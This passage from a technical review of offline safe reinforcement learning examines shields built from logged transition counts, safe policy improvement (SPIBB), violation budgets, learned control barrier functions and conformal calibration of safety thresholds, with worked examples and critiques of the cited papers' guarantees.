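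In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) examine what such methods can recover even with perfect data. An expert who never hits the wall also never enters an infeasible state, meaning one from which hitting the wall is inevitable. Avoiding the wall therefore leads to the same best behaviour as avoiding all infeasible states, so safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two. Under idealized assumptions, including an expert who visits every feasible state, they prove that the inferred set consists of the violations and the infeasible states. In simulations of a car with a round obstacle, the inferred sets roughly matched those from an exact solver.

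This helps in building a safety function, which must identify the infeasible states. But those states depend on how well the vehicle can brake, so a boundary learned on a dry road would misclassify some infeasible states as feasible on a wet one.

Qadri and colleagues also needed a simulator to train new policies in their experiments. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) treats states unlike the demonstrations as probably unsafe instead of inferring a constraint. This method, too, learns partly by acting, so a fixed log is not enough to train it.

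### Leaving safety to the safety function

An engineer who has a sound safety function can also train a policy for reward alone and rely on the function for safety at deployment. This requires no examples of violations, no written cost function and no optimal drivers. The induction argument applies to this policy too.

How well the policy does its task remains uncertain. A policy that has not learned the constraint may keep proposing actions that the safety function has to change, so that it executes more of the function's substitutes than its own actions. Training with the masked update reduces this problem. If the logged actions had already passed through the same function, a policy that stays close to them will mostly propose actions that the function allows. There is no direct test of this combination on logs without violations, and Xue and colleagues ran their policies without a safety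 function.

If a log contains late stops, the engineer should also run the function over it and remove every record from a state with no verified-safe action. At deployment, the function will always prevent the vehicle from reaching 6 metres at full speed, so the vehicle cannot obtain any reward recorded there.

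## Computing a shield from counts of logged transitions

Most safety functions need a model of the system. If the system has finitely many states and actions, engineers can estimate the model from the log by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. Galesloot and colleagues use such counts to compute a shield, a safety function that lists the allowed actions in each state. Because the estimates are uncertain, the shield's safety guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

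In Frozen Lake, one of the test tasks, a robot crosses a slippery 8 × 8 grid in which some cells are holes. It can move in four directions, and each move takes it in the chosen direction or to either side. That makes up to 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 possible transitions, each with an unknown probability. The method assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe (the holes) and which are targets (the goal).

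### An interval around each probability

Suppose the log contains $N$ examples of one action in one state. The share that led to a given next cell estimates the probability of that transition, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. All 768 estimates have to be right at once, so the method splits the total permitted error $\delta$ equally among them and allows each an error probability of $\delta_T=\delta/768$. The true probability then lies within

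$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

of the estimate. With $\delta=0.1$, this margin is about 0.22 for 100 examples, 0.07 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. The number of transitions matters much less than $N$. A task with ten times as many transitions would have margins only 11% wider.

The stated confidence is slightly too high, for two reasons. Galesloot and colleagues centre each interval on an estimate that mixes the observed frequency with some imaginary prior observations, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the observed frequency. The inequality also requires $N$ to be fixed in advance. In a log, $N$ depends on earlier outcomes, since a robot that falls into a hole doesn't try the same move again. Covering every possible $N$ up to 10,000 would make the margins about 40% wider.

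### The worst case and the threshold

The next step is to compute the chance of reaching the goal without first falling into a hole, under the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. Let $V(s)$ be this worst-case chance from state $s$ if the robot acts as safely as possible. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in a hole. For every other state,

$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s'),$$

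where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. The minimum is easy to find. Start every next state at its lower bound, then give the remaining probability to the worst next state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the second worst, and so on. Model checkers, programs that verify such properties automatically, can solve these equations for all states.

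An action passes if $Q(s,a)>1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Take a move that leads to a good cell with estimated probability 0.60, to a riskier cell with 0.35 and into a hole with 0.05. If the worst-case chances from the first two cells are 1 and 0.9, the estimates alone give the move a 0.915 chance of success. The worst case depends on the amount of data:

| Examples of this move | Highest probability of the hole | Worst-case chance of success | With $\theta=0.2$ |
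|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.70 | Blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.85 | Allowed |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.89 | Allowed |

If no action passes in a state, the method allows the action closest to passing and any others within a small margin $\kappa$ of it. The guarantee does not cover these states.

If we know which transitions are possible, we can also accept some actions without any data. For example, if none of the three cells that a move can lead to is a hole, the robot cannot fall in on that step.

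### Safe policy improvement

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a branch of offline learning in which "safe" refers to reward. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, require the new policy $\pi$ to earn nearly as much as the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

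$$V_r^{\pi}(s_0)\ \ge\ V_r^{\pi_\beta}(s_0)-\zeta.$$

Like the guarantee of Wei and colleagues, this is only relative to the behaviour policy, however often that policy crashes.

One way to meet it is to have enough data on every action in every state. A sufficient number of examples for each pair is

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this comes to about eight million examples of each pair.

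Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, needs less because it changes the behaviour policy only where the log has enough data. If the log contains no more than $N_\wedge$ examples of an action in some state, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the behaviour policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with more than $N_\wedge$ examples in that state. The learner therefore cannot favour an action because of an extrapolated value.

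The shield removes the blocked actions from the behaviour policy and spreads their probability equally over the allowed ones. SPIBB then uses this shielded policy as its fallback and improves it using allowed actions only. In the earlier example with four actions, suppose that $N_\wedge=3$ and that the log has two examples of action 1 and many of each of the others. Action 4 has the highest estimated value, followed by action 3, but the shield blocks action 4.

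| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| SPIBB | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shielded behaviour policy | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Shielded SPIBB | 0.233 | 0 | 0.767 | 0 |

The shield more than doubles the probability of action 1, which has only two examples in the log. With so few, the action can pass the threshold only if all its possible outcomes are acceptable, so the danger is small, but the action may earn little reward. The shield also changes the baseline for reward. Shielded SPIBB is designed to do about as well as the shielded behaviour policy, which may earn less than the original policy and did not produce the data.

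The theory of SPIBB assumes that the fallback policy produced the data. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on data collected with a random policy. It still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and $N_\wedge$ of 10 or less.

In their main experiment, on the 5 × 5 grid, they generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times. Ordinary offline learning improved on the behaviour policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them, so a lucky outcome made a bad action look good. SPIBB largely avoided these failures.

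The formal guarantee is almost useless at the settings people use. Galesloot and colleagues set $N_\wedge=3$ for Frozen Lake. At that setting, the SPIBB bound with 90% confidence permits a loss of about 475 times the largest possible return. In *More for Less* (2023), Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. They treated each action with many outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each, so the required number of examples per state-action pair grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly.

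*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) shows that the published safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, an algorithm that allows small changes to the policy where data are thin, relies on an assumption that can fail. The proof assumes that the next state is never much more uncertain than the present one. But if an action leads to $n$ states with equal probability, the log contains about $1/n$ as many examples from each of them, so their uncertainty is about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, which breaks the assumption when $n is large enough. The paper presents a corrected algorithm and proves it safe, but also reports that the provably safe methods need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful.

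### Results on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions. They used a total error of $\delta=0.1$ for the intervals.

| Task | States | Actions | $\theta$ | Weight of random actions in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs: reach a goal, avoid five traps | 50 | 4 | 0.2 | 50% |
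| Wet Chicken: paddle close to a waterfall | 26 | 5 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pacman: cross a maze with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 4 | 0.01 | 50% |

For each setting, they repeated the whole process 1,000 times, from collecting the data to evaluating the policy, and reported the average return over all runs and over the ten worst. With small datasets, the shielded methods did better on both measures. The difference was largest in Pacman, where the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average return than all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods usually did about equally well.

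The evidence on safety is indirect. In all four tasks, unsafe states, and only those, carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative return sometimes reaches an unsafe state. Shielded policies averaged above zero on three tasks and started slightly below zero on the random MDPs, but a positive average does not show that a policy is safe. If the goal is worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that falls into a hole in 40% of runs and reaches the goal in the rest still averages 0.2.

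In Pacman, the shield probably relied mostly on the list of possible transitions, which the unshielded methods did not use, or on the fallback for states where no action passes, rather than on the counts. With $\theta=0.01$, an action after which a ghost might catch the player can pass only if the margin $\eta$ is below 0.01. For a task of this size, that takes roughly 80,000 examples of the action in that exact state, and few of the 118,000 states can have had so many. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often the fallback applied. They also give two different values of the fallback's margin $\kappa$ for Wet Chicken, 0.05 and 0.5, and the larger one would block very little.

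What counts as a violation depends on the shield's specification. In Wet Chicken, the shield requires the boat to reach the edge of the waterfall without falling first. Once the boat reaches the edge, it has met this requirement, so a fall one second later does not count as a violation, even though the boat's task is to stay near the edge.

Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Sparse data give wide intervals, which make the shield overly cautious, but if the intervals are too narrow, the shield misses real dangers. A shield based on the worst case may also block actions that offer high rewards at a small risk. No single $\theta$ suits all amounts of data, because narrower intervals let more actions pass. They chose values of $\theta$ that work for small datasets, and in some tasks the shielded behaviour policy did worse as the data grew.

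All the data came from a policy that ran without a shield and acted partly at random. In Frozen Lake, it picked one of the four actions at random half of the time, so every action had a probability of at least 12.5% in every state, and 8,000 visits to a state yield about 1,000 examples of even the rarest action. If careful operators choose an action only 1% of the time, collecting 1,000 examples of it takes about 100,000 visits. In a real plant, acting at random half of the time would be more dangerous than most policies the shield is meant to control.

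### Small risks that add up

The shield's theorem guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$, that every allowed action leaves a chance of success of at least $1-\theta$ if the system acts as safely as possible from then on. Maximizing reward doesn't require a policy to act that way, so the theorem is weaker than a guarantee of "at most 20% risk".

Suppose a state has a perfectly safe route to the goal and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time and otherwise leads back to the same state. Taking the shortcut once and then the safe route carries a 10% risk, so a shield with a 20% threshold allows the shortcut. The shield allows it again each time the agent returns to that state, because the calculation leaves out the risk already taken. Over ten uses, the chance of failure is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Under a stricter threshold, risk can still accumulate this way, but more slowly.

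Galesloot and colleagues say they disregard past risk to keep the computation manageable. They call a policy "$\theta$-safe" if it uses only allowed actions, but such a policy may fail far more often than $\theta$. For example, with little data in Frozen Lake, the shielded policies avoided the holes but violated the requirement to reach the goal.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that shields with similar thresholds can fail badly even when the true probabilities are known. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, one such shield allowed every action, and an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479, the same as without a shield.

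To limit the total risk, a shield needs some record of the past. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a system passes through three states. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk, and each of the first two offers a choice between a safe action and one that also carries a 10% risk. With a limit of 20%, the system may take either of the risky actions, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would give 27.1%. Whether the risky action is acceptable in the second state therefore depends on what the system did in the first.

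Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind, even with a complete record of the run, can both guarantee a limit on the probability of a crash and leave every safe policy alone. In their argument, a coin toss sends a vehicle down one of two roads, each road offers a reckless action that is certain to end in a crash, and the limit is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one road meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both always crashes. When the vehicle is on the left road, the record doesn't show what the policy would have done on the right. The shield must therefore either allow recklessness on both roads, which is unsafe, or block it on one of them, which interferes with a policy that is reckless only there and meets the limit.

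They therefore settle for shields that meet the limit and cannot allow anything more without breaking it. One of their methods uses a log to approach such a shield. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds logged choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and keeps an addition only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. On their largest drone-delivery task, with a limit of 20%, the resulting shield allowed 74% of the choices of an agent trained only for reward, compared with 16% for a shield that allowed only the safest actions. But the method still needs the true transition probabilities, because it uses the log only to find choices worth allowing.

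### A budget for violations

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk using intervals estimated from samples. Their shield carries a violation budget $y$, the probability of a violation that is still permitted. It starts at the overall limit $p$. Before each action, the policy also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

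$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[v(s')\big]\le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge\beta(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk from $s'$ when the system acts as safely as possible. In an unsafe state $\beta=1$, so the budget there must be 1. If the policy chooses at random between actions, the left side of the first condition becomes an average over them.

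The shortcut fails with probability 0.1, and failure takes a budget of 1, so under a 20% limit the budget after one success can be at most $(0.2-0.1)/0.9=0.111$. After a second success it is at most $(0.111-0.1)/0.9=0.012$. Taking the shortcut a third time with certainty would need a budget of at least 0.1, so the shield blocks it. Two uses carry a total risk of 19%. The policy may use the remaining percentage point by taking the shortcut a third time with a probability of about 12% and the safe route otherwise.

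By the soundness theorem, every policy that obeys this shield keeps the probability of a violation at or below $p$ for all transition probabilities within the intervals. The expected budget starts at $p$, and the first condition prevents it from rising. Every run that has reached an unsafe state has a budget of 1, and no run has a budget below 0. The share of runs that have failed therefore cannot exceed the expected budget, which is at most $p$. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds for the real system with the same confidence. In the remaining 5% of cases, the dataset produces intervals that miss the true probabilities, and the guarantee then covers none of the system's runs.

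Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is nearly optimal. For every policy that meets the limit under all probabilities in the intervals, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost the same reward. This is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues because here the policy must specify in advance how it will divide the budget. In the example with two roads, it does so before the coin toss, for instance 1 for the left road and 0 for the right. This gives the shield the information about the other road that an ordinary shield lacks.

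The drawback is that the policy has to choose budgets as well as actions. The experiments used a simple rule for the budgets, which added the same allowance to the minimum risk of every possible next state. In the two-road example, this rule gives each road a budget of 0.5, so the policy can be reckless only half the time on either road.

A state with a higher unavoidable risk must receive a larger budget, so bad luck can increase the budget, as it can in Brahmanage and Kumar's method for expected cost. The limit applies to the risk of the whole run as assessed at its start, so a system with a 5% limit may reach a state halfway through a run where it is permitted a 30% risk.

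Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of three tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and collecting coins in Pacman while avoiding a ghost. In one variant of the grid task, the agent could touch a bomb if it reached a medic within ten steps and stayed there for one more step. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, then trained the policy online behind the shield. The shields built from intervals met the required safety probability throughout, although each estimate came from only 15 episodes. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact earned good rewards but often failed to meet the required probability with small and moderate samples. The interval shields earned less with few samples and came close to a shield with full knowledge as the samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave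 intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required probability.

They used exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are much narrower than Hoeffding's for rare events. If 1,000 examples of a move contain no fall, and the permitted error is the same as in the Frozen Lake calculation, the upper bound on the fall probability is 6.9% with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.96% with the exact interval. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 960 examples without a fall with the exact method and about 48,000 with Hoeffding's. The method of Galesloot and colleagues could use exact intervals too, but these also assume that $N$ was fixed in advance, so they would need a similar correction for logged data.

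### What the log does not contain

The samples for the violation budget came from a simulator, which can sample any action from any state. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each cell-action pair gives 22.5 million samples, including many next to bombs. A log, by contrast, contains only the actions that the behaviour policy took in the states it visited.

The soundness theorem still holds for a log, because it requires only that the intervals contain the true probabilities, and an interval from 0 to 1 always does. With uneven data, the difficulty is finding any shield. Suppose the robot sometimes slips into a cell where nobody has logged a safe way out. The worst-case risk there is 1, so a move with up to a 7% chance of leading there uses up 7 percentage points of the risk budget. A log that covers a small, closed set of states well is therefore more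 useful than one spread thinly over many. The shield needs only one well-documented safe action in each state the system can reach.

How a method treats an action that the log never contains depends on its design:

- With a list of possible transitions, the shield of Galesloot and colleagues blocks the action unless every possible next state is acceptable, except where no action passes and the fallback applies.
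- Without such a list, the action might lead anywhere, so a shield has to assume the worst.
- SPIBB copies the behaviour policy. Galesloot and colleagues estimate that policy from the log, which gives unlogged actions a probability of zero in visited states. In states that the log never visits, they assume that all actions were equally likely. Without a shield, the new policy would then act at random there.
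- DUIPI could originally choose actions that nobody had ever logged. Scholl and colleagues called this highly dangerous and set the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible.

The list of possible transitions matters for well-logged actions too. Suppose 1,000 examples of a move all ended in safe cells. The move carries no immediate risk if a fall is impossible, but if nobody can rule one out, the exact interval allows a fall probability as high as 0.96%, which gives a worst-case probability of 62% of at least one fall over 100 such moves. For a grid, the list can be written from the map, but for a chemical plant or a patient it would have to include every fault and side effect, which requires much of the knowledge that the method was supposed to replace.

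Alternatively, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If the lower bounds for the observed next states add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, less than $p_{\min}$ remains, so no other transition is possible. In a task the size of Frozen Lake, ruling out other transitions for an action that always had the same result takes about 250 examples when $p_{\min}=0.05$ and about 12,700 when $p_{\min}=0.001$. The log cannot confirm the assumption. If brakes fail once in 100,000 uses, a shield computed with $p_{\min}=0.001$ will treat that failure as impossible.

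Counting also requires the same state to occur repeatedly. The car from the earlier examples has a continuous distance and speed, so engineers would first have to round both. With 100 distances, 50 speeds and 20 accelerations, there are 100,000 state-action pairs, and 1,000 examples of each would take at least 100 million logged steps. Rounding also makes the intervals for the transition probabilities unreliable. The next state depends on the car's exact distance and speed, so a rounded state has no single transition probability to estimate. Careful drivers will mostly have driven at the slower end of each speed range, and a shield computed from their log would underestimate the danger for a policy that drives at the faster end.

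## Learning barrier and reachability functions from logged data

Engineers can learn a function that assigns each safe state a positive number and each unsafe state a negative one. They can do this instead of rounding the car's distance and speed to count transitions.

### Barrier functions and the quadratic program

A control barrier function $B(s)$ is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. The theory covers systems whose motion depends linearly on the action,

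$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a,$$

where $\dot s$ is the rate of change of the state, $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and $g$ describes the effect of the action. $B$ is a valid barrier if every state in the safe set has at least one available action with

$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big) + \alpha B(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. If the system always takes such actions, $B$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative.

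For the car, take $B = d - v^2/2$, the distance that would remain after full braking. It changes at the rate $-v(1+a)$, so the condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{\alpha B}{v} - 1.$$

At 10 metres and 3 metres per second, $B$ is 5.5. With $\alpha=1$ the car may accelerate at up to 0.83, while with $\alpha=0.5$ it must brake slightly. At the edge of the safe set, where $B=0$, the car must brake fully.

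The limit of 0.83 applies only if the filter corrects the action continuously. If the car held 0.83 for a whole second, it would then be 6.6 metres from the wall and need 7.3 metres to stop. That is why the limit for one-second actions was lower, at 0.65.

The distance $d$ alone is not a valid barrier. It shrinks at the rate $v$ whatever the driver does, so the condition becomes $\alpha d \ge v$. With $\alpha=1$, the infeasible state at 4.2 metres and 3 metres per second satisfies this condition, even under full throttle. A valid barrier has to exclude such states, and finding them is the hard part of building one.

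Given a barrier, the filter executes the nearest action that meets the condition:

$$a^\varphi = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,\hat a\big)+\alpha B(s)\ge 0.$$

This is action projection. The problem is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in the action, so it can be solved quickly. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) give a speed of about a thousand solutions per second.

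### Barriers from labelled states

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits a barrier $B$ to safe expert trajectories of a system with a known model. $B$ must be clearly positive at the expert's states and clearly negative at sampled points in a thin layer around them, and the expert's actions must satisfy the barrier condition.

Training can enforce these requirements only at the sampled points, so the proof of safety also needs a limit on how fast $B$ changes between them, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose $B$ is at most −0.1 at the sampled points in the layer and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. To guarantee that $B$ is negative throughout the layer, every point in it must lie less than 0.05 units from a sampled point. A grid this dense needs about 800 points to cover a square with sides of 2 units. In 11 dimensions,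 the size of the Hopper robot's state, it needs about $10^{20}$ points to cover a cube with the same side length.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to camera images and imperfect models, but the method still needs bounds on the model and measurement errors.

Castañeda and colleagues learn a barrier function from safe demonstrations alone. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then draw random actions in the logged states. If the imitation policy gives an action a low probability density, a learned model predicts the next state, and the training treats that state as unsafe. In a driving simulator, a controller that always drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time in contact with a wall. Filtering its actions with the learned barrier function reduced this to 1.6%. But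 unusual actions can be safe, so the method may treat safe states as unsafe. The paper also gives no safety guarantee, because training encourages the barrier condition only at individual points.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) learns $B$ from states labelled safe or unsafe. It adds a penalty that lowers $B$ at states that random actions would lead to, so that unfamiliar states look less safe. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the resulting filter reduced the average cost of five policies from 1.49 to 0.59. The same barrier without the penalty raised it to 2.34, and the method of Castañeda and colleagues raised it to 5.1, so a learned filter can make a policy less safe than having no filter.

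Tabbara and Sibai's labels mark only present violations. Under such labels, the car at 4.2 metres would be an example of a safe state.

### Passing safety information back along trajectories

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, address this problem. They start from a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in states that violate the constraint and positive in the others, such as the distance to an obstacle. The barrier should satisfy

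$$B(s_t)=\min\big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{a} B(s_{t+1})\big\}.$$

A state's safety is then the smaller of its present margin and the best margin still achievable. The paper derives the recursion from a continuous-time equation by replacing the rate of change of $B$ with the difference in $B$ between two consecutive states, so the recursion needs no model.

Suppose the log contains a run in which the car brakes fully from 4.2 metres. The margins are 4.2, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.3 metres. Working backwards, the recursion assigns −0.3 to all four states, so it correctly classifies the first as infeasible.

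V-OCBF's barrier is essentially FISOR's feasibility value with the sign reversed. The larger difference is that FISOR trains a policy to respect the value, whereas V-OCBF puts the barrier into a quadratic program that corrects any policy's actions.

The recursion also has useless solutions. If $B$ is −100 everywhere, both sides equal −100, and every state counts as unsafe. V-OCBF therefore trains towards a discounted target,

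$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,B(s')\}.$$

A constant no longer solves this equation unless $\ell$ is itself constant, and repeated exact updates converge to a single solution. However, discounting underestimates distant danger. With $\gamma=0.99$, the car at 4.2 metres has a value of −0.23 instead of −0.3, which still correctly classifies it as unsafe. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is 0.37, which wrongly classifies it as safe.

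The target uses the next state from the log and omits the maximum over actions, which would require values for actions nobody logged. With ordinary regression, $B$ would then estimate how safe the average driver is. V-OCBF instead uses expectile regression, as FISOR does, and a high $\tau$ moves $B$ towards the safest outcomes in the log.

FISOR first averages over the outcomes of each action, but V-OCBF applies the expectile directly to individual outcomes, so a good outcome counts the same whether it came from luck or from a good action. On Hopper, raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the cost from 0 to 0.27 and lowered the reward from 770 to 527.

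The quadratic program also needs $f$ and $g$. Tayal and colleagues train a neural network on logged transitions to predict them, but use it only at run time. If they used it to train the barrier, it would have to predict the results of unlogged actions, and its errors would make the barrier less accurate. The run-time filter doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because it may choose an action that is rare in the log.

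### The vehicle experiment

The main test uses a simulated vehicle that drives at a constant 0.6 units per second and can only steer. It must reach a goal in a 2-by-2-unit square with a round obstacle of radius 0.2 in the middle. The data come from 1,500 five-second runs, each with a random starting state and random steering. All the barrier methods correct the same imitation policy.

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Share of states that are safe starts |
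|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.92% | 20.45 | 42.51% |
| Robey and colleagues | 92.48% | 44.61 | 81.92% |
| Castañeda and colleagues | 92.87% | 48.23 | 83.32% |
| Tabbara and Sibai | 93.56% | 49.66 | 90.94% |
| FISOR | 95.78% | 52.33 | 90.14% |
| V-OCBF | 98.28% | 54.93 | 92.57% |

Each number in the first two columns comes from 500 episodes and five random seeds. The obstacle covers 3.1% of the square, so no method could reach 100% in the last column. The reward column adds little information, because the vehicle earns reward only until it collides. Robey and colleagues' method used a learned model here, so its proof does not apply.

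The imitation policy copied random steering, so it is a very weak baseline. FISOR is a more informative comparison, with about 42 unsafe episodes per thousand against 17 for the paper's method. The 98.28% figure matches the paper's result for $\tau=0.99$, but the stated setting for the main experiments is $\tau=0.9$, which gave 97.72%, still better than FISOR.

V-OCBF kept 99.52% of episodes safe when its quadratic program used the true dynamics, so the learned model accounts for roughly 70% of V-OCBF's failures. Cutting the model's training to a quarter tripled its prediction error and reduced safe episodes to 96.32%. Training the barrier itself through a learned model gave 94.64% safe episodes.

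The discount may explain some of the failures that remain with the true dynamics. The paper lists $\gamma=0.99$ and steps of 0.01 seconds, so an event one second ahead has a weight of only 0.37. For example, a vehicle that is 0.25 units from the obstacle's edge and heading for its centre will cut 0.05 units into the obstacle even at full steering. An exact solution of the discounted recursion still gives this state a value of at least 0.017, which counts as safe.

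In a second test, a boat crosses a river whose current reaches twice the boat's top speed, so the boat has to start avoiding obstacles well before it reaches them. V-OCBF kept 97.56% of episodes safe, compared with 88.43% for Robey and colleagues' method and 85.78% for FISOR.

Tayal and colleagues state that their barrier is "not a formally verified certificate". Their proof of safety assumes an exact barrier and exact derivatives, but in practice both come from neural networks fitted to finite data. Nobody has checked that the barrier condition holds between the logged states. If no available action satisfies the condition, the filter's quadratic program relaxes it by an amount $\delta$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda\delta^2$. The machine therefore always receives an action, though not necessarily a safe one. In the experiments $\delta$ stayed close to zero.

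### SafeFQL and a calibrated threshold

Engineers can measure how often a learned safety value is wrong even if nobody can verify it. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses fresh test cases to bound a model's error rate.

Their method, SafeFQL, trains a policy without a dynamics model or quadratic program. It learns one value function for reward and one for safety, where positive safety values again mean danger. A generative model learns to imitate the logged actions, and a second network then learns to produce an action in a single step while keeping it close to the first model's. If the safety value of the second network's action is zero or higher, training only makes the action safer, and if the value is negative, training increases the reward.

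The safety values come from the target

$$\max\{h(s),\ \gamma V_h(s')\},$$

which behaves oddly in safe states. For a car parked 5 metres from the wall, $h$ is always −5, but each update multiplies the value by 0.99 until it is practically zero. The exact solution is therefore zero for every state that can stay safe for ever, and the condition for pursuing reward would never hold. The form that FISOR uses, with the extra term $(1-\gamma)h(s)$, does not have this problem. The experiments may have used that form, or training may have stopped before the values faded.

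After training, engineers choose a threshold $\delta\le 0$ and treat only states with $V_h(s)\le\delta$ as safe starting points. To test a threshold, they draw $N$ such states at random, run the finished policy from each one and count the runs with a violation, $k$. The threshold passes if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. (The printed theorem defines the error rate in two ways. Under one of them the sum is empty when there are no failures, so even a single clean run would pass. The version here follows the proof.)

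Suppose the engineers want at most 1% failures with 95% confidence, so $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$. They run the policy from 500 starting states with $V_h\le 0$, then try three thresholds they had fixed in advance, beginning with the strictest:

| Threshold $\delta$ | Runs that started within it | Failures | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 400 | 0 | 0.018 | Passes |
| −0.05 | 460 | 1 | 0.055 | Fails |
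| 0 | 500 | 6 | 0.76 | Not tested, would fail |

They use −0.10. With no failures, 299 runs would have been enough, and with one failure, 473. Stopping at the first threshold that fails keeps the overall confidence at 95%. SafeFQL also moves from strict to loose thresholds, but uses the failures to set the first threshold, so its stated confidence is slightly too high. Testing the final threshold on a fresh set of runs would fix this.

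The result means that, with 95% confidence over the random choice of test runs, at least 99% of starting states drawn in the same way from within the threshold lead to a run without a violation. It does not guarantee that any particular state is safe. The failing 1% may all lie in one region of the state space, and a car that always starts there may always crash. If some starting states are ten times as common in use as they were in the test, the failure rate could be as high as 10%.

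The guarantee also applies only to the policy and environment that were tested. Retraining changes the actions the policy takes, and a wet road changes the results of those actions, so in either case the 400 clean runs no longer represent future runs. Adding a safety function also changes the executed actions, so engineers would have to repeat the test with the function in place.

The calibration cannot be done purely offline because it requires runs of the new policy, and the log contains only runs of the behaviour policy. Someone must therefore run an untested policy several hundred times, with some runs starting from states near the safety limit. Using a simulator avoids the danger, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator.

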